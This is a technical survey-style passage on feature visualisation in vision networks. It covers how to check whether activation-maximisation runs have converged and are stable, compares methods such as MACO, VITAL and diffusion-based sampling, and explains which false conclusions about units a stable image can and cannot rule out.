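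Changing the limit on an image's length can change which pattern activates the unit most. Suppose an image of length ρ gives an activation of ρ if it contains pattern A, and 2ρ − 3 if it contains pattern B. Pattern A gives the higher activation at ρ = 2 (2 versus 1), but pattern B does at ρ = 4 (5 versus 4). Both images are correct for their limits, and a report on this unit should include both.

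Xiao and Kreiman ran this kind of test on XDream, their gradient-free search. They varied five settings of the genetic algorithm separately for 40 units, ten from each of four layers. Performance stayed high over a wide range of values and collapsed only at extreme ones, such as a population of one or no mutation. They measured performance by activation, so the result doesn't show that the images stayed the same.

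Changing one setting at a time can also miss instability that appears only when two settings change together. Under a penalty of λ‖x‖², each plain gradient step on a linear unit multiplies the error by 1 − 2ηλ, and the run converges only if ηλ is below 1. Starting from η = 0.4 and λ = 1, doubling either setting raises ηλ to 0.8 and the run still converges, but doubling both raises it to 1.6 and the run diverges. It is therefore worth including a few runs with two settings changed together.

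To judge whether a setting matters, we run the optimisation from the same starting points with each value of the setting, then compare the differences between values with the differences between restarts. If a new learning rate changes the image no more than a new seed does, the learning rate is not a separate source of instability.

### Comparisons with noise, photographs and an untrained network

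An activation is hard to interpret without a reference. Bladon and Bent measured each region's predicted activity for five noise images and, for the face region, for a line drawing and a photograph of faces. In the face region, predicted activity was −0.020 for noise, 0.039 for the drawing, 0.080 for the photograph and 0.339 for the optimised image. The optimised image's value was about four times the photograph's, though one photograph is a weak sample. The noise baseline can also distort comparisons between regions. MT showed the largest increase over noise, 0.70, partly because its predicted activity for noise was −0.21.

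If a natural photograph meets the same limits as the optimised image and scores higher on the same objective, the run did not reach the maximum. Xiao and Kreiman compared their optimised images with the best of 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs. For one output unit, the optimised image scored 72.42, which was 1.79 times the best photograph's score of 40.55. In samples of 100 to 10,000 photographs, the best one typically scored well below the best in the full collection, so a run can beat a small sample and still end far below the maximum.

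A ratio above 1 doesn't show that the run found the highest peak or that the picture is faithful. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reports that visualisations usually activate units far more than natural images do, and that networks process the two along largely different paths.

Another check is to run the same recipe on a copy of the network with random weights. If restarts agree just as well there and the images look just as structured, the agreement comes from the architecture and the recipe, not from what the network learned. Activations in a random network are on a different scale, so raw values aren't comparable. Cadena and colleagues made this comparison for their diverse image sets after dividing each network's activations and image distances by the corresponding values from runs without the diversity term.

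To test whether the search itself works, which these comparisons can't show, we need a unit whose best image we already know, such as a linear filter with the image's norm fixed. A recipe that fails this test won't be reliable on a real unit. Xiao and Kreiman built a simple model with a known best image and found that XDream essentially recovered it in most cases.

Erhan and colleagues checked each pattern against the other units, normalising each unit's responses because some units respond to very many patterns. This check is also useful here, because an image that recurs across restarts but activates every unit equally may be an artefact of the optimisation procedure.

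### An illustrative log

The numbers in this example are invented. The run uses random transformations and optimises a 64 by 64 pixel colour image to activate a channel. The table gives the image's distance from mid-grey, the channel's activation on the untransformed image, and the length of the gradient averaged over 100 transformed copies.

| Step | Activation | Gradient length | Distance from the image in the previous row | Image length | Pixel values at limits |
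|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 9.6 | 0.09 | – | 19.6 | 3% |
| 1,280 | 10.0 | 0.03 | 12.1 | 20.1 | 3% |
| 2,560 | 10.1 | 0.02 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 3% |
| 5,120 | 10.1 | 0.02 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 3% |

Judged by these columns alone, the run has converged. The activation and the image length are flat from step 2,560, so the image isn't growing. Few pixels are at their limits. At the last step, G = 0.02 × 20.2 / 10.1 = 0.04, so a 1% change to the image would raise the activation by at most about 0.04%.

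The distances contradict this. They grow by a factor of 1.4 with each doubling, from 12.1 to 17.0 and then 24.1, which is the ratio for random wandering. The last two images both have length 20.2, so their cosine similarity is

1 − 24.1² / (2 × 20.2²) = 0.29.

Both images have an average activation of 9.4 under 100 fresh transformations, so neither depends on exact alignment with the pixel grid. When we slide one image across the other, their similarity rises from 0.29 to 0.95 at a shift of 5 pixels across and 3 down. The pattern has settled except for its position, so more steps would only move it around.

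Fourteen restarts then fall into two groups. After alignment, the similarity is at least 0.85 within each group and about 0.2 between them. Images for different units in the same layer have similarities of 0.1 to 0.3, so the two groups are no more alike than images of different units. One group has eleven restarts with activations near 10.1, and the other has three with activations near 9.7. The groups rely on different channels in the preceding layer.

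The highest activation from any of 50,000 photographs is 6.2, so neither group of restarts has obviously failed to climb. The unit probably has at least two facets and a free position. Three of 14 restarts is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 51%, so the sizes of the basins remain uncertain. The next test is whether photographs that strongly activate the unit also fall into two groups that match the optimised images.

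### Signatures and next tests

Several causes can produce the same signature, so the last column of this table gives a test that helps to separate them.

| Signature | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at zero from the start, image unchanged | Inactive unit with no gradient | Start from a photograph that activates the unit, or maximise the value before the ReLU |
| Activation and image length both keep growing | No upper limit on the objective, or a penalty that is too weak | Fix the length and check whether the pattern stops changing |
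| Image length grows while activation is flat | Activation that ignores contrast, or a saturated class probability | Rescale the images to equal length and compare them; for a class, switch to the logit |
| Objective falls and the image flips with growing contrast | Steps too large for the steepest direction, often because of a squared penalty | Halve the learning rate, then the penalty weight |
| Image oscillates at a steady size | Kink, steps of fixed length, or random transformations | Halve the step size and see whether the movement shrinks by half or by about 30% |
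| Activation flat while the image moves | Slow approach to a flat peak, a drifting position, or hovering | Double the steps twice, compare the distances, then compare the images after the best shift |
| High activation without transformations, low average with them | Pattern tied to the pixel grid | Repeat the run with random shifts |
| Restarts form several groups | Several facets, or one pattern with different details | Compare channel averages in the preceding layer and look for matching photographs |
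| Every restart gives a different image | Unfinished runs, or images that follow the seed | Double the steps, then run the same seeds on other units |
| Restarts agree, but a new setting changes them all | Constraint or parameterisation that selects the image | Run several values of that setting and keep only the features that recur |
| Best photograph scores higher than the image | Poor local maximum, or a run that stopped too early | Start a run from that photograph |

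## Which changes make a run stable, and what do they cost?

Smaller steps, averaging, a better starting image and preconditioning change how the ascent moves but not its objective, so the target is still the input that activates the unit most. Norm limits, penalties, random transformations and priors change the objective or the set of allowed images. They often produce clearer and more repeatable pictures, but each picture then shows only what activates the unit strongly under those added conditions.

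### Smaller steps, averaged images and better starts

Smaller steps help when a run overshoots a peak, jumps across a kink or hovers because of random transformations. In the earlier model of hovering, x ← (1 − η)x + ηξ, x keeps varying with a standard deviation of 0.16 if the learning rate is held at 0.05. If the learning rate at step t is 1/t instead, x is the average of all the noise so far, and its standard deviation is 1/√t, or about 0.02 after 2,560 steps.

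Shrinking the steps is risky because it stops any image from changing, even one far from a peak. Suppose the learning rate η starts at 0.05 and falls by 1% per step. The learning rates add up to only 5, however long the run lasts. In a direction with curvature 1, this leaves about 0.7% of the initial error, but in a direction with curvature 0.01 it leaves 95%. Holding the learning rate constant until the image has nearly stopped drifting, and only then reducing it, is safer. The gradient averaged over many transformed copies of the image shows whether it stopped at a peak.

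Averaging late images also reduces hovering. In the same model with η = 0.05, the average of the last 1,000 values has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Averaging helps at a kink too. A run that alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 averages to 0, the exact peak, although one that alternates between 0.03 and −0.07 averages to −0.02. Averaging blurs the pattern if it is drifting across the image, so we should check that the average image, rescaled to the required length, activates the unit about as strongly as the individual images do.

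If a run stalls because the unit is inactive, we can start from a photograph that activates it. The objective stays the same, but the photograph largely determines which basin the run begins in, so the result can't show what we would find from other starts. The ascent may also barely change the photograph. Nguyen and colleagues describe adversarial examples in which a network labels a slightly altered picture of a school bus "ostrich". Someone who saw only the final image would think the unit detects buses. Subtracting the starting photograph from the result shows what the ascent added.

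### Preconditioning

Preconditioning addresses slow progress in some directions. Suppose the image is x = Pz, where P is an invertible matrix and the ascent changes z. A gradient step in z moves the image by

x ← x + ηPPᵀ∇f(x).

Since P is invertible, PPᵀ∇f is zero only where ∇f is zero, so the run can settle at exactly the same smooth peaks as before. A small enough step still increases f, because ∇fᵀPPᵀ∇f is positive wherever ∇f isn't zero.

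Rescaling the variables can make ascent much faster. Gradient ascent on the earlier objective −½(a² + 100b²) took about 460 steps at η = 0.01 to remove 99% of the error in a. Substituting b = z/10 makes the curvature 1 in both directions, so a single step with η = 1 reaches the peak.

But the run takes a different route, which can end at a different peak. In the earlier example of coarse and fine patterns, a run that starts with both contrasts at 0.2 ends at the fine pattern. If the coarse pattern's contrast changes four times as fast, a run from the same start ends at the coarse pattern.

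*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether its Fourier preconditioner only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a regulariser. The slow improvement of very long runs, mentioned earlier, suggests that it only saves time. But the preconditioner seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even when the authors switched off every other regulariser. They also found it hard to compare the methods fairly because they need different settings.

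Stopping the run early could produce both observations. Suppose the preconditioner scales a coarse wave by 1 and a fine wave by 0.01, and a linear unit has equal gradients for both. Plain ascent on the coefficients then moves the coarse wave 10,000 times as far as the fine one. With Adam, which gives the coefficients steps of similar size, the ratio is about 100. A run that stops early therefore looks smooth even though nothing in the objective penalises fine detail. If this is the whole explanation, fine patterns should return in much longer runs. If they don't, the preconditioner has probably led the run to a different peak.

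### Limits on length and penalties on roughness

Fixing the image's length or penalising its squared length stops the unlimited growth seen in the ReLU example. The run then searches for the pattern that activates the unit most at a given contrast, or that gives the highest activation after subtracting a contrast penalty of a given strength.

Programs often implement such a penalty as decay, shrinking the image slightly at every step:

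x ← (1 − λ)x + η∇f(x).

For a linear unit with gradient g, this run converges to ηg/λ, so halving the learning rate η halves the contrast of the final image. If we instead include the penalty in the objective, its gradient is also multiplied by η, and the point of convergence doesn't depend on η. Because the learning rate affects the final image when decay is used, a report should give both η and λ.

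Blurring the image at each step is a common way of removing high-frequency noise. *Feature Visualization* points out that this is equivalent to a squared penalty on each Fourier component, whose strength depends on the component's frequency. Another option is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Both methods also suppress fine patterns that the unit really detects.

How much detail a smoothness penalty suppresses depends on its formula. A sharp edge of height 1 adds 1 to a penalty on squared differences. Spreading the edge over ten equal steps reduces this to 0.1, so the penalty favours blur. A penalty on absolute differences is 1 in both cases, so it does not favour blurring an isolated edge, but it is still large for fine stripes, which consist of many edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving strong edges, is a partial remedy. If a unit's picture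 is smooth, we should repeat the run with a weaker penalty before concluding that the unit does not respond to texture.

### Random transformations

Random transformations discourage patterns that activate the unit only at one exact alignment with the pixel grid, because the objective becomes the unit's average activation over shifted, rotated and rescaled copies of the image. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a general penalty on high frequencies.

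Averaging over random shifts can remove real preferences along with artefacts. Suppose a linear neuron at one position detects stripes that repeat every 8 pixels. If we shift the image by a random whole number of pixels from −16 to 16, the neuron's average response to those stripes is 3% of its peak. Even small shifts can severely affect a neuron at a single position, but they have little effect on a channel because its average response hardly changes when the image shifts.

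We can reduce the hovering that transformations cause by averaging the gradient over k transformed copies at each step. This reduces the noise by a factor of √k but requires k times as much computation.

### MACO: fixed magnitudes and free phases

Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude, which sets the strength of a wave, and a phase, which sets its position. Fel and colleagues introduced MACO in 2023, a method that fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and optimises only the phases. They chose this constraint because people recognise objects mainly from phase. It also addresses the excess of fine detail that they had measured in visualisations of vision transformers.

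Fixing all the magnitudes also guarantees that a maximiser exists, because it fixes the length of the image and the phases, which run in a circle from 0 to 2π, form a closed and bounded set. The pattern can still appear at any position, because shifting an image with wrap-around changes only its phases.

A linear unit shows what else the constraint changes. If W is the Fourier transform of its weights and r the fixed magnitudes, the activation is proportional to

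Σₖ |Wₖ| rₖ cos(φₖ − arg Wₖ).

The best phases are those of the weights, but the strength of each wave comes entirely from natural images. Two units whose weights have the same phases but very different magnitudes therefore get the same picture. Where a wave's weight Wₖ is zero, its phase has no gradient and keeps its random starting value. The unit does not respond to this wave, but the wave still appears in the image at full strength, with a phase that differs between restarts.

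Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 Fourier recipe on 500 ImageNet classes and three networks. MACO's images were closer to photographs of the same class on all three networks. On FlexiViT, MACO's Fréchet inception distance (lower means more realistic) was 231, compared with 250 for the Fourier recipe. Six other classifiers assigned the intended class to between 64% and 96% of MACO's images, compared with 25% to 61% of the Fourier recipe's.

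They also recruited 191 people online and analysed the answers of 174, excluding those who had performed significantly below chance. Each participant saw 57 pairs of images. Each pair showed the same photograph with different parts covered, and the participant chose the image they thought activated an output unit more. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high with MACO as with the 2017 recipe when a mask hid unimportant areas of the visualisation, and 1.9 times as high without the mask. The 2017 images did not help significantly more than no images. This is direct evidence that MACO's images are informative, although the study covered only output units.

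In an ablation on FlexiViT, the constraint alone didn't produce this improvement. MACO also crops the image at random, to about a quarter of its area on average, and adds random noise. With both transformations, the logit was about 5.1 and the distance from real photographs about 210. Without them, the logit rose to 11.7, but the distance rose to 325, slightly worse than the 313 of the Fourier recipe without transformations. Fel and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between realism and activation. They add that informative visualisations, including those of spurious features, may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

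### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image to produce activations similar to those of about 50 reference images in several layers, instead of maximising the activation. The reference images are either photographs of a class or image patches that strongly activate an inner unit. For each channel, the program sorts the activations at all positions and compares them with the sorted reference values, averaged over the reference images.

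Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are (5, 1, 3) for the optimised image and (2, 6, 4) for a reference. The program pairs the values by rank, so the targets for the optimised image are (6, 2, 4). Each activation is off by 1, and the mean squared error is 1. This error can't fall below zero, so the ascent can't gain indefinitely by raising contrast. The loss also penalises an image that repeats the same pattern everywhere, because its channels have more high values than those of real photographs. The loss doesn't depend on the positions in the reference, so it only partly constrains how the parts are arranged.

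For inner units, the method first multiplies each activation by a relevance score, an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. Without this weighting, the picture of an ear detector could include grass from around the animals in the reference images.

Görgün and colleagues tested several methods on ImageNet classes, with three random seeds per class, including MACO, the Fourier recipe and DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses activation statistics. The results for the classifier ResNet50 are below. CLIP is a separate network that matches images to text.

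| Images | ResNet50 picks the intended class | Fréchet distance | CLIP picks the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier recipe | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

The CLIP results are the strongest evidence for VITAL, because the Fréchet distance here uses the ResNet50 features that VITAL itself tries to match. MACO's low scores need some caution, because in the evaluation by Fel and colleagues, other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of its images for a related network, ResNetV2. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, and in the later study, raising MACO's resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels reduced its score from 29.4% to 2.1%.

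For 90 inner units, Görgün and colleagues compared the optimised images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. When a VITAL image and one of these photographs were chosen at random, the VITAL image activated the unit more about 56% of the time. The figure was 26% for MACO and 31% for the Fourier recipe, although both methods are designed to maximise activation. Either these runs had not reached the maximum, or their constraints and transformations kept them below it.

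In a study with 58 participants, descriptions of VITAL's class images were closer to the true class name than descriptions of MACO's or DeepInversion's images. A second study, with 42 participants, used the task with covered photographs. For inner units, 95.2% of answers were correct with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier recipe. For output units, the figures were 100%, 92.9% and 90.5%, but the gap between VITAL and MACO is three answers out of 42. These scores don't measure whether different restarts produce similar images.

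VITAL's picture shows what the reference images have in common, as the network represents them, so it is unlikely to reveal an unusual input that activates the unit more strongly than any photograph. Adding 20 reference images from outside the class lowered CLIP's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.3%, yet ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of the results to the intended class. The network's own classification therefore does not reveal a poor reference set. Choosing the references at random, without regard to class or activation, made the pictures incoherent.

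This dependence can also be useful. Görgün and colleagues grouped the reference patches for one channel and obtained separate pictures of a mattress and a racing car, where MACO had produced a single image. VITAL still handles complex scenes badly, and some classes, such as scorpions in one vision transformer, are not clearly visible.

### Learned priors and what they may add

A learned prior makes a stronger assumption about what images look like. In one method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a generator network G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image, and the ascent maximises

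f(G(h)) − R(h),

where R keeps the code in a normal range. A small change to the code alters many pixels together, which avoids isolated noise and helps to produce whole objects instead of scattered pieces. The question becomes which of the images that this generator can draw activates the unit most.

The main objection to using a generator is that the image's content may come from the generator rather than the unit. If the generator had learned to draw birds only on branches, the image for a unit that detects birds would include a branch, and every restart would probably repeat it. Realism scores can't show where the content came from, because any method that searches among realistic images will score well. Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of their comparison for this reason.

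A good generator can also draw unrealistic images, and Nguyen and colleagues report that theirs could produce blurry, cut-up and wrongly coloured ones. When they trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, the visualisations showed the swapped colours. They also searched for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch", and obtained branches without birds. When they removed the bird from a real photograph, the network still described one, so the missing birds correctly indicated that the network could describe a bird without one in the image.

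These tests show that the generator doesn't always impose normal colours or expected objects, but they don't identify where a particular detail in another picture came from, which the survey lists as an open problem. Repeating the run with a different generator is a useful check, since a detail that disappears probably came from the first generator.

### A distribution in place of a single image

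The methods so far all look for one best image per run. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose sampling many images from a distribution instead. Let p(x) be the probability density of natural images and s(x) the unit's activation. They define

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) makes the total probability 1. At β = 0 we get ordinary natural images, and a larger β gives more weight to those that activate the unit.

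This formula follows from a requirement. Among all distributions q whose average activation is at least m, we want the one that departs least from p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, satisfies

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βE_q[s] − log Z(β).

The first term on the right is never negative, and the average activation E_q[s] is at least m. Therefore the divergence is at least βm − log Z(β), and q_β attains this value if we choose β so that the average activation under q_β is m.

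The distribution can exist even when the activation has no maximum. Take p = N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and s(x) = ax. Completing the square gives

exp(−x²/2 + βax) = exp(−(x − βa)²/2) · exp(β²a²/2).

The last factor doesn't depend on x, so q_β is N(βa, 1). For a = 2 and β = 1, the samples are centred on 2 and their average activation is 4. Plain gradient ascent on the same unit would never converge. Sampling works here because p falls off faster than exp(βax) grows. If the activation were x² instead, Z(β) would be finite only for β below 0.5. Zhou and colleagues note that pixel values are bounded in practice, which removes this problem.

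A squared penalty would also lead to the centre of this distribution, since βax − x²/2 is highest at x = βa, but samples from the distribution are spread around that point. If each of the 12,288 values in a 64 by 64 colour image has variance 1, a typical sample lies about √12,288, or 111, from the centre. The single best image can therefore be quite unlike a typical sample.

Zhou and colleagues treat penalised activation maximisation as a limiting case of a related family, exp(β(s(x) − λR(x))), in which β also multiplies the penalty. As β grows, this family concentrates on the maximiser if there is only one. The samples in the Gaussian example instead keep the same spread and move further out as β grows.

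Samples are supposed to differ, so stability now means that two large batches contain the same mix of images. This mix depends on the unit, but also on β and on how common each pattern is in natural images. Suppose 90% of natural images contain a pattern that gives an activation of 10, and the other 10% contain one that gives 12. The second pattern appears in 45% of samples at β = 1 and in 86% at β = 2, so both patterns are visible at either setting.

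Zhou and colleagues draw samples using a diffusion model as an approximation of p. At each denoising step they add the gradient of the unit's activation, multiplied by a guidance strength. They tested this on 100 features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder found in the vision model DINOv3. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which optimises the text prompt of a diffusion model, and adjusted all three methods to reach similar activations.

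| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP image quality | Average interpretability rating from four people (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 1.95 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 16.20 | 0.579 | 2.92 |

The raters saw four images per feature without knowing which method produced them. Two language models also gave the new method the highest ratings, and different raters' descriptions of its images agreed slightly more closely. The quality score is weaker evidence, because a diffusion model is built to produce good-looking pictures. High ratings also show only that people saw a clear shared theme, which may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can hide unnatural patterns the model relies on, and that sampling takes more time and memory than ordinary optimisation.

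Their paper also contains an instability theorem about hard activation thresholds. Suppose we keep only natural images with an activation above m₁, then raise the threshold slightly to m₂. If images between the two thresholds have nonzero probability, the divergence from the first distribution to the second is infinite, because the second gives those images zero probability. The distributions q_β, by contrast, change smoothly with β. The theorem is therefore an argument against explaining a unit by the set of natural images above a hard threshold. It doesn't show that gradient ascent fails to converge or that different restarts give different results.

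## What false conclusions follow about the feature, and does a stable image rule them out?

Reading the image from a failed optimisation as a description of the unit leads to false conclusions. A stalled run can make a useful unit look meaningless, and the average of several restarts can show a pattern that hardly activates the unit. Comparing the image with photographs, or running it through the network again, exposes most of these errors. A stable image rules out only some of them, because even the exact maximiser shows how the unit behaves at one extreme, not how it responds to ordinary images.

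### The misreading that each failure invites

A run that stalls ends in noise or flat grey, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the unit detects nothing in particular. The risk is highest for selective units, because a unit that fires for one image in a thousand is more likely to be inactive at a random start than one that fires for half of all images. The comparison with photographs described earlier corrects the error. If a photograph activates the unit and the run doesn't, the picture gives no information about the unit. If no photograph activates the unit either, the unit may be dead, or the dataset may not contain what it detects.

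If every run ends at the same facet, a mixed unit seems to have a single purpose. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars, but it would look like an animal detector if all restarts produced images of animals. If 600 photographs strongly activated such a unit, 400 showing animals and 200 showing cars, the label "animal detector" would be wrong for a third of the unit's strong responses.

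The most activating photographs may not reveal this mistake. If animals activate the unit up to 10 and cars only up to 7, the top nine photographs may all show animals. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) mentions the same criticism of optimised images, that they can miss features that produce only 70% of the maximum activation. *Feature Visualization* points out that a dataset has the advantage of containing images at every level of activation. We should therefore look at photographs from several levels, not only the top.

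Averaging restarts can produce a picture of something the unit doesn't detect. In the earlier example of coarse and fine patterns, where the activation is x + 1.2y − 3xy, the average of the two maximisers contains both patterns at half contrast. Its activation is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.75 = 0.35, compared with 1 and 1.2 for the maximisers. Combining the patterns suppresses the unit, and at full contrast the activation falls to −0.8, but a reader who saw the average image would probably conclude that the unit detects the combination. Measuring the activation of the average image is enough to reveal this error.

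Choosing the clearest image favours what the researcher expects to see. If a unit has nothing to do with faces, but each restart has a 20% chance of producing something vaguely face-like, the chance that at least one of five restarts looks like a face is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The replaced face panel in Bladon and Bent's figure carries a small risk of this kind. To avoid it, we can show every restart, or decide before the runs which one to show, such as the one with the median activation. Someone who doesn't know the expected answer can then describe the images.

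Researchers also adjust their methods and keep the changes that make the images easier to understand, as an essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems points out. Clear images are therefore weak evidence that the units are easy to understand. Geirhos and colleagues chose the number of steps that looked best for each of the six images in one figure, and their choices ranged from 6 to 512. They remark that there is no principled way to choose.

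Peak activations also depend on the limits placed on the input, which makes them easy to misread. Take two linear units with weights (3, 4) and (5, 0). Among inputs of length 1, both peak at 5. Among inputs with pixel values between 0 and 1, the first peaks at 7 and the second still at 5. Using a different limit for each unit could therefore change either comparison, even though the network is the same.

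Raw peaks aren't comparable even when the limits are identical. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles the unit's peak but leaves the network's output unchanged. Dividing each peak by the unit's highest activation on a fixed set of photographs removes this arbitrary scale. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, they stopped each run according to the relative activation it had reached, so that the images would be comparable in how well they activated their units.

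Other failures lead to errors of the same kind:

| What went wrong | Mistaken reading | Evidence that corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast grew without limit | The unit needs extreme contrast | Its activation for the same pattern at several fixed contrasts |
| The gradient added a fine grid | The unit detects fine texture | Photographs of fine textures, and the same image shifted by one pixel |
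| The image followed the seed | The unit detects an object left over from the start | Runs from the same seed for unrelated units |
| A penalty smoothed the image | The unit ignores texture | Sharp and blurred copies of the same photographs |
| A generator added a background | The unit needs that background | Photographs with the background removed |

### Dog heads or fur: unit 143 in layer mixed4a

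In the best-known example of a corrected reading, the optimiser did not obviously fail. An ordinary run for unit 143 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet produced eyes and downward curves, which a reader could take for the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then jointly optimised several images, using a diversity term, and compared the results with photographs. Each new observation ruled out one of the readings that fitted the original image.

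| Possible reading | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The unit needs eyes | Some of the diverse images have none |
| The unit needs downward curves | One of the diverse images has upward curves |
| The unit needs a dog | A photograph of a spoon activates it |
| The unit responds to texture like that of fur | None of the above |

The first two rows hold only if the diverse images activate the unit strongly, so anyone repeating the exercise should measure each image's activation separately.

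The last reading is also imprecise. According to *Feature Visualization*, the spoon resembled dog fur in both texture and colour, so it doesn't show which of the two matters. Greyscale copies of the photographs would help separate the effects of texture and colour. To find out whether heads contribute anything beyond their fur, we could cover the head in a photograph of a dog, then cover an equal area of fur on its body instead, and compare the drops in activation.

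More restarts of the ordinary run might not have helped. Suppose a unit's activation is

f = 10a + b,

where a is the contrast of a fur texture, b is the contrast of a pair of eyes, and both lie between 0 and 1. The only maximiser has a = 1 and b = 1, so every successful run draws fur and eyes at full contrast. Yet removing the eyes lowers the activation only from 11 to 10. A maximiser can include anything that raises the activation, however slightly, and it doesn't show which parts are necessary. We don't know whether this is why eyes appeared for unit 143, but the example shows how a perfectly stable image can support the wrong reading.

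### Whether the network processes the image like a photograph

A stable image could also mislead because it activates the unit in a way that photographs never do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the output-class units of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). They chose these units because we already know what each one should respond to. If an image optimised for "cat" excites the cat unit for the same reasons as a photograph of a cat, the two images should also produce similar activations in earlier layers.

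They picked ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each with the 2017 method, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. To compare two images in a layer, they used Spearman's rank correlation. This replaces each activation by its rank within the layer and then correlates the two lists of ranks. It is 1 if both images put the layer's activations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For each layer they calculated three averages:

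- s_same, between photographs of the same class
- s_diff, between photographs of different classes
- s_opt, between optimised images and photographs of the same class

The normalised similarity is

(s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A value of 1 means an optimised cat is as similar to photographs of cats as they are to one another. A value of 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of other things are. For example, if the three averages were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21, the result would be 0.1. Unrelated photographs can also have correlated activations, so s_opt is hard to interpret without this normalisation.

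In about the first two thirds of the layers, the normalised similarity was close to 0, meaning the network processed images optimised for a class no more similarly to photographs of that class than to photographs of other classes. The similarity rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation gave the same overall result.

An optimised image may have unusual colours or edges, so differences in the earliest layers would not be surprising. Geirhos and colleagues consider differences in the middle layers more important, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. They conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

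To check whether any unfamiliar image would fail this test, Geirhos and colleagues calculated new baselines from photographs in ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which has none of them. In nearly all layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than optimised images were to photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result, but the optimised images may fail only because they are much further from ImageNet than either collection is.

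The result could have other explanations. The measurement compares activations position by position, so an image with the right parts in unusual places can score low even if the same channels respond. Photographs of one class also differ in layout, but probably less than a photograph differs from an optimised image with scattered pieces. Averaging each channel over positions would show how much layout affects the score. The optimised images also came from runs of 512 steps, a fifth of the number in the 2017 recipe, and the similarity score doesn't show whether those runs had converged.

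Geirhos and colleagues say that a visualisation must pass their check to be trusted, but that passing is not enough. Highly activating photographs show why. They pass because the network processes them like other photographs, but they can still mislead a reader who sees nine dogs and overlooks that the unit responds to fur. If an optimised image passed, that would show that the network processes it like a natural image, but the reader would still have to work out which part of the image matters.

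Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while leaving its behaviour on ordinary images almost unchanged, which is another reason not to rely on stability alone.

### What the exact maximum and minimum leave open

A mathematical result in the same paper covers the best possible case, in which an optimiser finds the exact inputs where a unit's activation is highest and lowest, along with the activation at each. The question is whether we can use these to predict how the unit responds to other inputs.

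Geirhos and colleagues consider functions f from images with pixel values between 0 and 1 to activations between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation supplies

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max),

which are the two extreme inputs and their activations. A decoder is any rule, human or automatic, that turns these four items into a prediction for every input. One trivial decoder always predicts the midpoint (f_min + f_max)/2, and it is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2.

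According to the theorem, no decoder can guarantee anything better for a general neural network. For every decoder and every network function f, there is another network function f′ with the same Φ for which the decoder's largest error is at least half the range. This holds even if we know the function is piecewise linear, as in ReLU networks, or that it never decreases.

The proof needs only two functions with the same extremes. For an image with a single pixel x, they can be

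f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) and f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x).

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while the second rises immediately and reaches 1 at x = 0.5. A decoder receives the same visualisation for both, so it must make the same prediction for both. Its prediction at x = 0.5 is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

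These functions have flat stretches, so their extreme inputs are not unique. If the first function instead rises to 0.01 at the halfway point and the second to 0.99, each has one minimiser and one maximiser, and the unavoidable error is still 0.49.

A second theorem shows that the two extremes aren't enough even for an easier task, reliably judging whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. At x = 0.5, for example, the activation is closer to the minimum for f₁ and to the maximum for f₂.

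Even when a unit is known to be linear, its minimum and maximum may not identify its function. With two pixels, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but for the white image (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Because the pixel values are limited, these extremes don't determine the weights, as with the earlier linear unit in the unit square. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could make such a function recoverable, as fixing the length did in that example.

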